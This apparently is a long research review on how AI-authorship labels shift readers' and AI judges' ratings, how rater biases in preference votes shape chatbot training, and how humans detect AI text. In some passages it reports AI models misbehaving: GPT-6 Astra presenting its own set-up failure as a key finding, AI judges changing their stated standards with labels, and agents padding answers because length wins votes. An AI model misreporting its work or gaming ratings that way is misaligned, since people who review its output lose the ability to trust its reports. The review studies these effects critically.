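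The AI models also had to explain their choices, and their standards often changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented alien vocabulary when the labels were true and dismissed the same words as excessive when the labels were swapped. To see how common this was, Haverals and Martin had 14 models write passages in all 30 styles and judge one another's work against Queneau's. They compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages under opposite labels.

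The models changed their choice in 32.5% of these pairs. When a model cited rule-following in both explanations, it used that argument to support different passages 30% of the time. With clarity, this happened only 9% of the time, perhaps because clarity is easier to see in the text itself. These reversals do not show how the models decide, because the models chose first and justified the choice afterwards. The people in the experiment gave no reasons, so their responses provide no evidence that human readers reverse their standards in the same way.

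One exercise required writing without the letter "e", a rule anyone could check. The translation of Queneau follows it, while GPT-4 broke it nine times. The AI models still chose GPT-4's passage 64% of the time when it was labeled as human, up from 29% with the true label. People chose it less often with the human label, 18% of the time compared with 39%. That drop is based on only 64 choices and could be chance, but the false label clearly did not make people favor the passage as it did the models.

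### Trust in the person who used AI

A label can also change what readers think of the writer. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this across several occupations and kinds of work in *The Transparency Dilemma*. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and people who disclosed AI use were trusted less in every one, according to a university press release (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

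People who knew AI well and used it often also lost trust. According to a summary from OBHDP (2025), the journal that published the research, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. Much of this work involved tasks other than writing, so the percentages are not estimates of how much a label lowers a text's rating.

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) compared the same readers' ratings before and after a disclosure of AI use. They asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as an apology, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel, and to rate each author. They then told the readers that AI had generated or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted the sentences in question and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had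 actually written all the texts, with minor human corrections, and the researchers chose the shares and the highlighted sentences at random.

The more of a text was attributed to AI, the lower readers rated its author's trustworthiness, care, competence and likability. Trust and likability fell most for personal messages, such as letters to friends. Perceived competence fell more for descriptive texts, such as encyclopedia entries, than for personal messages. Readers apparently came to doubt the quality that the text had seemed to show in its author, which was affection in a letter and knowledge in an encyclopedia entry.

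Their comments support this. In 144 of them, readers doubted the author's credibility or expertise, and in 103 they complained of too little effort. Another 132 objected to a mechanical or unnatural style, although the text hadn't changed since they rated it. Either the news made them notice the style or they were looking for a reason to lower the rating, much as the AI models did with Queneau. When the stated share was 0%, many readers thought better of the author than before.

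This design asks readers for a second rating right after giving them a piece of news, which suggests that they should change their answer. Randomly assigning the shares helps, because it allows a comparison between readers who all received some news. But the average drop could still be larger than it would be for someone who sees a label before reading.

### Perceived accuracy and persuasion

The best sample of ordinary readers comes from Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses were shown a news article about universal basic income. For about half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The statement lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly lowered readers' interest in the policy.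 It did not detectably change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation.

Some participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in the news. This weakened the label effect, although Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. Based on their figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Part of the effect may therefore have been surprise, which would fade as AI text becomes familiar. They tested only one topic, and far fewer people in Britain knew about AI in 2024 than do now.

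*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also found that a label need not change people's views. 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. People may trust a source less and still accept an argument they can judge for themselves.

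### No reliable effect in a short-fiction experiment

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable label effect for stories, although a strong one seems likely there because many readers value a human author. Three hundred Americans each read one of two stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The author line named a fiction writer called J. Taylor, named the AI system Claude, or was missing.

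The analysis covers 254 people. Todasco and Cesare had decided in advance to exclude anyone who misremembered the author line or failed a question about the story. On a seven-point scale that combined creativity, enjoyment, recommendation and originality, the average was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

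The experiment was large enough to detect a label effect that explained about 4% of the variation in ratings, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 points between the highest and lowest of three evenly spaced groups. The observed effects explained only 0.6% to 1.2%. Ratings were 0.20 points higher with the human label than with the AI label, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.24 to 0.64, so the AI label could moderately lower ratings, have no effect, or slightly raise them.

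The result is therefore compatible with a much larger body of evidence. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants, who consistently gave lower ratings when they believed that AI had written or helped to write a text. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. A 6.2% drop from Todasco and Cesare's human-label average would be about 0.3 points, which is well inside their interval. They would have needed about 370 people per label, instead of about 80, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size.

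The fiction result still makes a very large penalty for short, cheerful stories unlikely. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the larger project, also found no meaningful effect for short stories. Anyone who cites only the experiments with a clear penalty will overestimate the effect of a label.

The label did affect how long Todasco and Cesare's readers thought the story took to write. They guessed that J. Taylor had spent 148 minutes on it and Claude 6 minutes. Readers who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more, but perhaps they assumed it took longer because they liked it. If perceived effort strongly influenced enjoyment, such a large difference in the guesses should have produced a clearer difference in the ratings, unless something else about the AI label offset it.

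Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had the AI label, while those with a high opinion showed no such preference. The label effect in any study therefore depends partly on who takes part, and an average near zero can result from opposite reactions cancelling out. The effect also depends on whether readers notice the label, and 43 of the 300 could not correctly recall the stated author.

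### What makes the effect larger or smaller

A short label leaves readers to guess how much the AI did. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Altay and Gilardi that linked distrust of AI-labelled headlines to the assumption that AI had done all the work. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels, reports the same finding and notes that readers distrusted even true headlines. A label that describes a smaller role for AI should therefore reduce trust less.

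Careful wording does not seem to remove the penalty. Schilke and Reimann tried statements that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it, and trust still fell. In newsroom tests described in Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, learning that AI was involved affected readers more than any reassurance about how journalists had used it. These results leave open whether careful wording can make the loss of trust smaller.

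The audience and the kind of text also matter. In *LLM or Human?*, 69 people with a background in machine learning compared human, AI-edited and AI-written versions of research abstracts. Readers who knew which version was which rated all three higher than those who had to guess, according to the literature review in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026). Perhaps uncertainty bothered these experts more than AI did. All the labels were true, though, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of a label from the effect of the text.

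Leysen and colleagues tested how the stated degree of AI involvement affects ratings, but with AI reviewers instead of human ones. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, now requires every paper to include a section on how its authors used AI. The researchers replaced only that section in 150 papers submitted for the 2027 conference, using statements that described different degrees of AI use. In October and November 2026, six AI systems produced 23,652 reviews of the altered papers. The table shows how three of the statements changed the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. The systems gave these ratings without first writing a review.

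| AI reviewer | Help with writing | AI agent ran the research | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

Disclosing AI help with writing did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings, and neither did disclosing help with code or research where the researchers tested it. Jev, Sonnet and Argon gave significantly lower ratings when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and every reviewer gave lower ratings when told that AI had done everything. The label lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's rating by 4.12 points, but by only 0.51 when the model had to write a review first, so examining the paper more closely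 may reduce the label's influence.

Small penalties can still change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer ranks all the papers and accepts the top 27.4%. When a single accepted paper disclosed that an AI agent had done the research, the significant penalties raised its risk of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points beyond the normal variation between repeated reviews. But the study used only one wording for each level of AI use, and among the statements disclosing AI use, only the one saying that AI did everything lacked a sentence in which the authors took responsibility. Some of that penalty may therefore be for missing accountability.

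Labels can also change how people judge texts that do not have them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes research in which people found items without a warning more credible when other items carried warnings about disputed content. This happened even when the researchers explained how they assigned the warnings. *Unspectacular Feed* reports a similar result for AI labels on images. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

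This spillover can make a label's effect look larger than it is. Suppose all posts on a website would score 5.0 without labels. After the website labels some of them as AI, the labelled posts score 4.7 and the others 5.2. The gap is 0.5 points, but the label lowered the AI posts' scores by only 0.3. Researchers can separate the two changes only if another group sees the same posts without labels. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, each person read only one story, so nobody could compare a labelled story with an unlabelled one. The Replicant Effect, in which readers distrust AI-like profiles when they believe that a set is mixed, is another reason to expect different results on a real website.

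### Who discloses

Researchers assign the labels in experiments, but elsewhere writers usually decide whether to disclose AI use, and few do. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025 about 40 journal articles showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. In American newspapers, only seven of 200 articles flagged for AI use disclosed it.

Labelled AI texts are a self-selected sample. If the chance of disclosure depends on quality, they are not representative of AI text in general, just as the AI texts that readers notice are not.

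Suppose that half of all AI texts are good, and that writers disclose AI use for 8% of the good ones and 2% of the poor ones. Then 5% of AI texts have a label, and 80% of those are good. If the rates were reversed, only 20% would be good. Either pattern is plausible. Careful writers may be more willing to describe their methods, or skilled writers may hide their AI use because they have more reputation to lose.

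Comparing labelled and unlabelled texts on a website is also misleading because the unlabelled group contains all the undisclosed AI text. If labelled texts get lower ratings, the cause could be the label, the kind of writer who discloses or the quality of the text. Comparing one writer's labelled and unlabelled texts does not settle this either, since the writer may disclose only when AI did most of the work.

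The penalties discourage disclosure. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* describes the choice as one between losing trust now and risking a greater loss later. A writer who cares only about trust should disclose if

D < q · E

where D is the trust lost by disclosing, E the trust lost through exposure and q the chance of exposure. If exposure costs one and a half times as much as disclosure, staying silent is the better bet unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. Writers can also disclose but understate what the AI did. Leysen and colleagues warn that penalties in peer review would encourage this for the very uses of AI that conferences most need to know about.

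### Whether the effect is an error

The simplest argument that label effects are errors is that a label doesn't change the words. Whether a passage avoids the letter "e" does not depend on who wrote it, and an AI model that overlooks nine violations because of a human label has made a mistake. An invented word that is imaginative when Queneau writes it should still be imaginative when a label attributes it to GPT-4. Leysen and colleagues apply this argument to science. Many conferences hide authors' names so that reviewers judge only the work, and a reviewer would not normally mark down a paper because a student had collected the data.

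But readers often have to judge things they cannot see on the page. They rarely check a news article's facts themselves, and authorship can be evidence of whether anyone did. In Russell and colleagues' fact-check, newspaper articles flagged as AI-generated were about eight times as likely to contain errors as those classified as human. A reader who knew this would have good reason to put less trust in an article labelled as AI-generated. The drop of 0.163 points in Wang and colleagues' study looks modest compared with that difference.

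Readers also can't see effort or sincerity in a text. A letter of apology matters partly because the sender took the time to find the words, so a reader who learns that a chatbot wrote it has learned something relevant about the sender. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann argue that effort and responsibility are credible signals of commitment because they are a burden to take on. Nakano and colleagues asked readers to rate the author, so those readers had good reason to revise their opinion of the author's expertise after learning that AI had supplied it.

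Experiments with false labels cannot show that this reasoning is wrong, because the researcher deliberately breaks the usual connection between the label and how a text was produced. Readers who rely on that connection reach a false conclusion because they were given false information. To find out whether readers overreact, researchers would have to compare the label effect with the real difference between AI and human texts of the same kind, for instance in their error rates.

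Some penalties are harder to defend. Readers learn little about a writer's judgment from a statement that AI only corrected the spelling, yet Schilke and Reimann found that even disclosures of proofreading reduced trust. Writers have a reason to understate their use of AI, so readers may reasonably doubt such a statement, but honest writers then lose trust because others are dishonest.

Leysen and colleagues accept that a reviewer may doubt experiments run by an AI agent, but they think the reviewer should then check the data and code more closely instead of giving a lower rating. This seems right when the reviewer can make that check, but a reader who has only the text has to use whatever they know about its author to decide how far to trust it.

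## What these distortions do to the ratings used to train AI

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers, so whatever sways those choices can also shape the chatbots. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

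Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. The formula can be written as logit P = r(A) − r(B), where the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) describes how a reward model learns to score answers from raters' choices. The model scores the answer a rater preferred and the one the rater rejected. Its penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability of the rater's actual choice according to those scores. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training reduces the average penalty. When the chatbot then trains on the reward model's scores, it also gets a deduction for moving too far from its starting point.

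The reward model learns which answer won but not why. Suppose raters respond to an answer's quality, q, and also to how human it sounds, h:

logit P(A preferred) = [q(A) − q(B)] + λ[h(A) − h(B)]

Here λ is the weight raters give to sounding human. Suppose answer A is 0.3 worse than B in quality. If both sound equally human, the logit is −0.3 and A wins 43% of the time. If A sounds more human and this adds 0.5, the logit is 0.2 and A wins 55% of the time. A reward model fits these choices perfectly by scoring A 0.2 higher, so the chatbot learns to write more like A. Collecting more ratings would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise.

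### Do raters reward answers that sound human?

Readers tend to like texts they think a human wrote, which suggests that λ is positive, but that evidence comes from comparisons between human and AI work. In preference data, models usually wrote both answers, and the raters know it. If both answers have the same AI habits, h(A) − h(B) is zero and the extra term disappears, however large λ is. Raters also don't have to guess who wrote each answer, so they can only react to the style itself.

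In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) used an older language model to measure how human an answer's tone was. They compared how well the answer fitted after "he said" or "she said" with how well it fitted after "it said". In five preference datasets, the preferred answers had a slightly less human tone on average, though greetings were an exception. By this measure λ is negative, but the measure counts phrases such as "Happy to help!" as human in tone, and many readers would now associate them with chatbots.

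Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a measure closer to h in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*. They trained models on human answers and scored each text by how much this training raised its probability. The scores identified the human answer in almost every pair of human and AI answers, but in three preference datasets they barely predicted which answer people preferred. Among answers of similar length, the relationship disappeared or reversed. These datasets date from 2021 and 2022, when few raters could have had firm ideas about AI style, so λ may be larger today, though the 0.5 in the example remains hypothetical.

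### Length and formatting

Length and formatting are easier to measure. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, and people compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths. It won 57% when the lengths were similar and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

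Huang and colleagues then added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, in the same way as the λ term above. The table shows their results as the chance that an answer beats an otherwise equal rival when it has one standard deviation more of a feature. The last column uses figures that the leaderboard Arena.ai published in 2024.

| Feature | First round | Second round | Arena.ai |
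|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 54% | 60% | 56% |
| List items | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Headers | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Bold text | 56% | 50% | 50% |

Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since each round had only about a thousand usable votes. But they suggest that a correction based on one set of votes may not work for the next.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used far more data, 137,293 votes from a French government website for comparing chatbots. In its fullest analysis, increases of one standard deviation in bold text, length and vocabulary variety were associated with 11%, 8.3% and 16.8% higher odds of winning, respectively. The largest of these effects would raise a 50% chance of winning to only about 54%. But training can still reward these features, because a chatbot can use them in every answer.

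Bold text mattered much less after several exchanges (3.1%) than after one (15.8%). People may rely less on appearance as a conversation goes on, or those who continue may be more careful readers. These figures also do not prove bias, because a longer answer may be more complete and a better model may organise its answers more clearly. To separate these explanations from bias, researchers would have to change the formatting while keeping the content the same.

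### Who rates, and what they rate

All these effects are averages over the people who took part. Anyone can vote on a public leaderboard, and Huang and colleagues collected some of their votes at a conference on language models, where the visitors are not typical users. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) instead recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, with quotas for age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruits study participants for a fee. People who sign up for paid studies are also self-selected.

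Raters' standards change over time too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes on the website Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only votes between models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. New voters were stricter than earlier voters had been when they started, and returning voters became stricter, although Chen and colleagues could identify voters only by network address. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024. Choices between two answers therefore seem more stable over time than verdicts such as "acceptable", which may mean something different a year later.

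Voters on these websites usually bring their own prompts. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, only 7% of the questions they could classify were about writing, so a chatbot could write badly and still rank high. Some voters also choose which models to compare. In the French data, 19% of the votes were on pairs that users had selected.

Zilinskas and colleagues left ties out of their analysis, as is common in such work. In Petrova and colleagues' study, people declared a tie in 10% of the overall comparisons but in 65% of those about trust, ethics and safety. Dropping those ties would leave only the minority of cases in which someone saw a clear difference. The Bradley–Terry formula also doesn't account for how good the two answers are in absolute terms, so choosing the better of two terrible answers counts as much as choosing the better of two excellent ones.

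People who read two answers and leave without voting can also bias the result. Suppose visitors are evenly split between a long answer and a short one, but 40% of those who prefer the long one vote and only 20% of the others do, perhaps because impatient people tend to prefer short answers and skip the vote. The long answer then wins two-thirds of the votes. Voters may not have read everything. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French website's data, warns that some may judge by length, tone, formatting or even how quickly an answer appears.

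Expertise can reverse a preference. Expert writers chose prompted AI passages 27% of the time, while general readers chose them 57% of the time. These rates correspond to Bradley–Terry score differences of −1.0 and +0.3. If one rater in ten were an expert, the pooled rate would be 54%, and a reward model trained on the pooled ratings would learn to favour passages that the experts clearly disliked.

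Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* suggests a reason for such differences. Raters with little training reward superficial tricks, such as "It's not X, it's Y", which impress at first but irritate people who have seen them many times. A rater who compares two answers can't tell that a chatbot uses the same trick in every conversation. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but chatbots certainly do overuse some patterns. *Antislop* (2025) reports that some are more than 1,000 times as frequent in AI text as in human writing.

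### When participants submit AI text

Paid participants can also submit a chatbot's text as their own. Researchers often ask participants to explain an answer in a few sentences, partly to catch people who click at random. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers and detection programs could tell AI-written explanations from human ones. Readers were right 76% of the time, and Lebrun and colleagues called the programs "completely unusable". Commercial detectors are much better now, though less so on passages this short.

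An accuracy of 76% is too low for screening. If readers were equally accurate on human and AI answers, and AI wrote 10% of the answers, about three-quarters of the answers they flagged would be human. Lebrun and colleagues did not measure how many participants submit AI text. They cite an earlier estimate that 27.4% of 709 responses to a survey may have come from bots, but that estimate covers automated responses of any kind and is weak evidence of how many participants use chatbots today.

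Contamination harms preference data and detection studies in different ways. Suppose human raters prefer answer A 40% of the time, a chatbot would pick it 80% of the time, and a quarter of the raters secretly let the chatbot choose. A then wins half of the comparisons, and a reward model trained on them partly learns to predict the chatbot's choices instead of people's. In a detection study, AI text among the supposedly human samples can make judges look less accurate than they are. If a judge has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, d′ is 2.6. But if AI wrote 20% of the "human" texts, the measured false-alarm rate would be 26% and d′ would appear to be 1.9.

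### A possible feedback loop

If raters dislike the recognisable habits of AI writing, training on their choices could remove those habits without improving anything else. The reward model would learn to give text with these habits lower scores, the chatbot would stop using them, and readers in later studies would find its text harder to recognise. Under the formula above, a new version that gained 0.5 from sounding human and nothing in quality would beat the old version 62% of the time. Some steps in this loop are supported by strong evidence, but evidence for others is missing.

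Huang and colleagues provide evidence that training on votes changes style. After the first round, each AI agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever". The median answer from the chatbot that improved most grew from 61 tokens (words or parts of words) to 508. Eight of the ten chatbots gained on a fixed reference model in the ratings, even after adjustment for style. However, changes in the ratings were unrelated to changes on benchmarks of ability.

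Some of the gains were substantive, though. Answers of 61 tokens were often too short to be useful, and the agents learned from the votes that some answers were incomplete and some refusals needless. Another chatbot improved considerably without writing longer answers. The agents also had extra training time and faced new voters, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the votes.

Training after the initial stage of learning from text seems to have made AI writing more recognisable so far. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models continue human texts before and after this later training. The detector Pangram flagged 9.2% of the continuations written before it and 98.5% of those written after. The later training usually includes example answers as well as ratings, so ratings may not have caused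 all of the increase. Xu and Zubiaga found that training one small, older model on preferences made its text longer, more repetitive and easier to detect.

Yuan and colleagues explain how preferences could have this effect even if people wrote every answer in the training data. In theory, training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly the model is held to its starting point, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Suppose 50% of people would open an answer in a plain way, 30% in a friendly way and 20% with a striking contrast, and these openings earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the model would open 53% of its answers with the contrast, up from 20%. Raters may like the contrast, but using it that often makes a chatbot easy to recognise.

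Yuan and colleagues trained models on human answers, giving more weight to the answers people preferred. These models fitted new human answers less well than models trained on all the answers equally. Shuffling the weights at random did at least as much harm, so the uneven weighting caused the poorer fit, not a dislike of human writing.

Developers have nevertheless reduced some well-known habits of AI writing. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by a digital marketing agency, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers do. But its rate of saying what things are not is 12 times that of human writers. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 also uses far fewer em dashes than its predecessor, but that 2,548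 words, phrases and sentence patterns are at least twice as common in its articles as in human ones.

Removing a habit does not necessarily make text seem more natural. 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Claude Fable 5.2 used 99% fewer em dashes than the previous version and gave answers 43% shorter. It had an estimated 25% chance of seeming more natural than the previous version. Anthropic had not explained which change in training caused the drop in em dashes, so attributing it to raters' dislike is an inference.

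The effect on later detection studies is also mostly inferred. Russell and colleagues found that contractions and slang in o1-pro's articles fooled one of their experts, but did not trace that style to training ratings. If readers' tastes keep moving away from AI style, as Read expects, a new model might score well in blind tests mainly because readers have not yet learned to recognize its style.

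### Remedies

The most common remedy is style adjustment, which estimates the effects of length and formatting and subtracts them from the scores. Zilinskas and colleagues' full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But adjusting for formatting did not bring the ranking closer to any of seven benchmarks of ability. Its correlations with all seven were slightly lower, by amounts that could be due to chance. The adjustment may remove real differences in quality along with bias, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

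Developers can also test whether a reward model has learned to favour long answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test made up of real votes in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would fail every case. Developers also need votes in which people preferred the longer answer, because a model could pass this test by always choosing the shorter one.

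Asking raters to apply detailed criteria and justify their choices may reduce their preference for longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), where raters did both, the longer answer won only 51% of comparisons. But the answers were short pieces of role-play, and winners and losers differed in length by a median of only three tokens, so the criteria may have had little to do with the result.

Training can use expert judgment without a panel rating every answer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that current reward models wrongly reward poor AI prose. Its method generates rubrics that score expert human writing above a model's own attempts, then trains the model on those rubrics. It reports large gains over standard training. But a rubric chosen to separate experts from models may penalize harmless AI habits as well as bad writing, and training on it would then reward h again as if it were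 quality.

Rater-specific models preserve disagreements between raters instead of averaging them. Petrova and colleagues give each model an overall score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. A developer could add expertise in the same way, which would keep the expert writers' −1.0 separate from the general readers' +0.3. The number of distinct tastes may be manageable, since *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that 21 categories covered more than 90% of the reasons people gave for their choices. Even with these models, the developer still has to decide whose tastes to follow.

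Researchers can make that decision by reweighting the votes to match a chosen population. Suppose 80% of voters are young and prefer answer A 60% of the time, while the older 20% prefer it 40% of the time. A wins 56% of the votes. In a population that is 30% young, it would win 46%. Petrova and colleagues reweight their results to census data. This method assumes that older people who vote resemble those who don't. If they differ, weighting by age can't correct the result.

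Chen and colleagues propose a different correction for changing standards, which is to have people keep judging some pairs of unchanged models. Any change in the verdicts on those pairs then reveals a change in the raters. They estimated the drift in raters' standards from other models' pairs, and subtracting it reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes for a model from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points.

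## Checks that depend on people noticing machine output

Editors, peer reviewers, examiners, forum moderators and survey researchers handle text that they expect people to have written. Many have no better safeguard than their own sense that something looks machine-written. People who approve the work of AI systems, by contrast, already know that a machine wrote the report or code, and have to notice any errors in it.

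### Recognising AI text and finding errors

Signal detection theory applies both to examiners checking whether AI wrote an essay and to people checking AI work before approving it, but the signal differs. Examiners look for AI authorship, so correctly flagging a flawless AI essay is a hit, while people approving AI work look for errors. Being good at one task doesn't necessarily make someone good at the other, because the evidence is different. The name Emily in a news article may suggest that AI wrote it, but doesn't show whether the statistics are right. To find a false statistic, the reader needs a source or some knowledge of the subject.

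Russell and colleagues' newspaper fact-check found errors in 41% of AI articles and 5% of human ones. These rates allow a rough estimate of how well an editor could catch errors just by recognising AI text. Suppose 90 of 1,000 articles are AI text, and an editor recognises and rejects all 90 and no human articles. About 37 of the rejected articles would contain errors and 53 would not, while about 46 faulty human articles would get through. Perfect recognition of AI text would stop only 45% of the faulty articles, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4 for detecting errors. If only ten of the 1,000 articles were AI text, it would stop about four of the 54 faulty ones.

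Reviewers who know that a machine did the work can still miss its mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how AI models performed on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer would have had to examine the set-up to discover the mistake. The best models met 65% of the criteria for human employees on average, and people still had to find and fix what was wrong.

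### Ten thousand items

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 items are AI text. This base rate of 1% is not unusually low for a screening task. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women. The table applies the rates from Russell and colleagues' first experiment to the 10,000 items. It also shows how the experts would perform if they raised their criterion to 1.4, which minimises total errors at this base rate.

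| Judges | AI texts caught | AI texts missed | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 93 | 7 | 327 | 22% |
| Experts with the stricter criterion | 60 | 40 | 12 | 84% |
| Non-experts | 57 | 43 | 5,118 | 1% |

If each flag takes 20 minutes to investigate, the experts' 420 flags create about 140 hours of work and the non-experts' flags more than 1,700. Investigating the non-experts' flags is little better than checking items at random, since a random selection of the same size would include about 52 AI texts, only five fewer than the non-experts caught.

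The number of known cases understates the total, because an AI text becomes a known case only if someone flags it, someone else investigates and the investigation proves AI use. Suppose an office receives 100 AI texts, can investigate 420 flags and can prove AI use in half of the AI texts it investigates. If the experts flag the texts, the office would record about 46 cases. If the non-experts flag them, it could investigate only a small part of the flags, which would include about five AI texts, and it would record two or three cases. A low count can therefore mean that few people used AI or that the check works badly, and a rising count may mean only that the office has hired more investigators.

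Reviewers cannot correct this from experience because they rarely learn that they missed an AI text. Rereading the unflagged items would hardly help, since only about one in 1,300 of those the experts passed is AI text, and the rereader would have no correct label to check against.

### Seeding known items

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers detect AI text by mixing in texts whose authorship it already knows, a method called seeding. If reviewers flag 80 of 100 seeded AI texts, their hit rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 87%. The share of seeded human texts they flag gives their false-alarm rate. The organisation then removes the seeds so they don't affect real decisions.

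Airports already do this with X-ray images of luggage. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that many countries require a system that projects images of guns or explosives into the X-rays of real bags. When a screener detects one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. It also records each screener's results, and screeners who fall below a set standard in a month must take remedial training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that screeners would otherwise lack this feedback because real threats are so rare.

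Screeners can check their suspicions more easily than people who judge text. A suspicious bag goes to a second search, typically a test for traces of explosives and a search by hand, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. An editor has no equivalent way to check who or what wrote an essay, so seeds may be the only items for which the editor can be sure of the answer.

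Medical researchers have used seeding to compare everyday work with a test. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) spread 50 cases with cancer and 50 without across nine months of a hospital breast-screening service's normal work, so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in everyday work than in the later session. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since people can also read more carefully when they know they are taking a test.

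This prevalence effect is a reason to doubt the first row of the table. Russell and colleagues' experts achieved their hit rate on an even mix of human and AI texts, so they might catch fewer than 93 AI texts when only 1% of items are by AI. Their false alarms might also fall, and seeding would show either change.

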